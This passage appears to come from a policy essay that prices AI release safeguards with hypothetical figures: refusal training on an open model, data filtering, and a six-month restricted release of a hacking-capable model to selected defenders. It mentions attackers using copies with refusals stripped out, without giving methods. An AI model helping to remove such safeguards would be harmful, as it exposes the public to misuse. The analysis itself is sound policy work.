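Now suppose a developer publishes the first open model at its level of ability, and this adds 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of the epidemic, or $350 million in expected harm. Before publication, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Attackers who account for 10% of the danger don't know how to remove the refusals, but most of them find a copy that somebody else has altered, so the training removes only 2% of the danger. Nobody sees the refused requests, so there are no warnings to follow up.

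The refusals therefore prevent $7 million in harm a year. They cost little, because the training is cheap and honest users can also find an altered copy, so assume a total cost of $3 million. On these figures, the developer should include the refusals even though they do very little.

The answer to the sixth question can easily reverse this. If there was more than a 2% chance that the developer would have kept the weights private without the refusals, the refusals add more expected harm than they remove, leaving aside their cost and the model's value to honest users. The condition for net harm is very easy to meet here because a barrier that removes 2% of the danger can offset hardly any increase in exposure. Such refusals therefore don't give a developer a good reason to publish the weights.

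The case for a safeguard that survived tampering would be much stronger. If filtering the training data cost $20 million a year and halved the danger, it would avert $175 million in expected harm. By the same calculation, it would reduce expected harm only if the chance that the developer would otherwise have held back was below 50%.

### A restricted release

For the last case, suppose a company has a model with new hacking abilities and offers it only to selected defenders for six months. If everyone got the model at once, attackers would do an expected $10 billion of damage before defences caught up. Defences improve at the slow rate used earlier (θ = 24 months), so by the value-of-delay formula the six-month delay averts 22% of the damage, or about $2.2 billion. The restriction costs $250 million a month in useful work that people outside the scheme can't do, including defenders who were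 not selected. That comes to $1.5 billion over six months, which is less than the damage averted, so the restriction is worth having.

The delay stops being worth having if the defenders waste the time. If they work at half speed until attackers have the model, it averts only about $1.2 billion in damage, which is less than it costs. A company in this position should therefore check how many flaws its partners have repaired and how many users have installed the repairs. If those numbers are very low, the company has to speed up the repairs, perhaps by paying for them, or accept that the restriction is mostly keeping a good tool from people who could use it.

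Each month of delay averts less harm than the one before because defences keep improving. With these numbers, after about a year, another month would cost more than the harm it averts. The restriction should end sooner if a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards. If that happens after two months, the restriction will have averted about $0.8 billion in harm at a cost of $0.5 billion, and the company should end it then. Keeping it for the full six months would add another $1 billion in costs without delaying any attacker.
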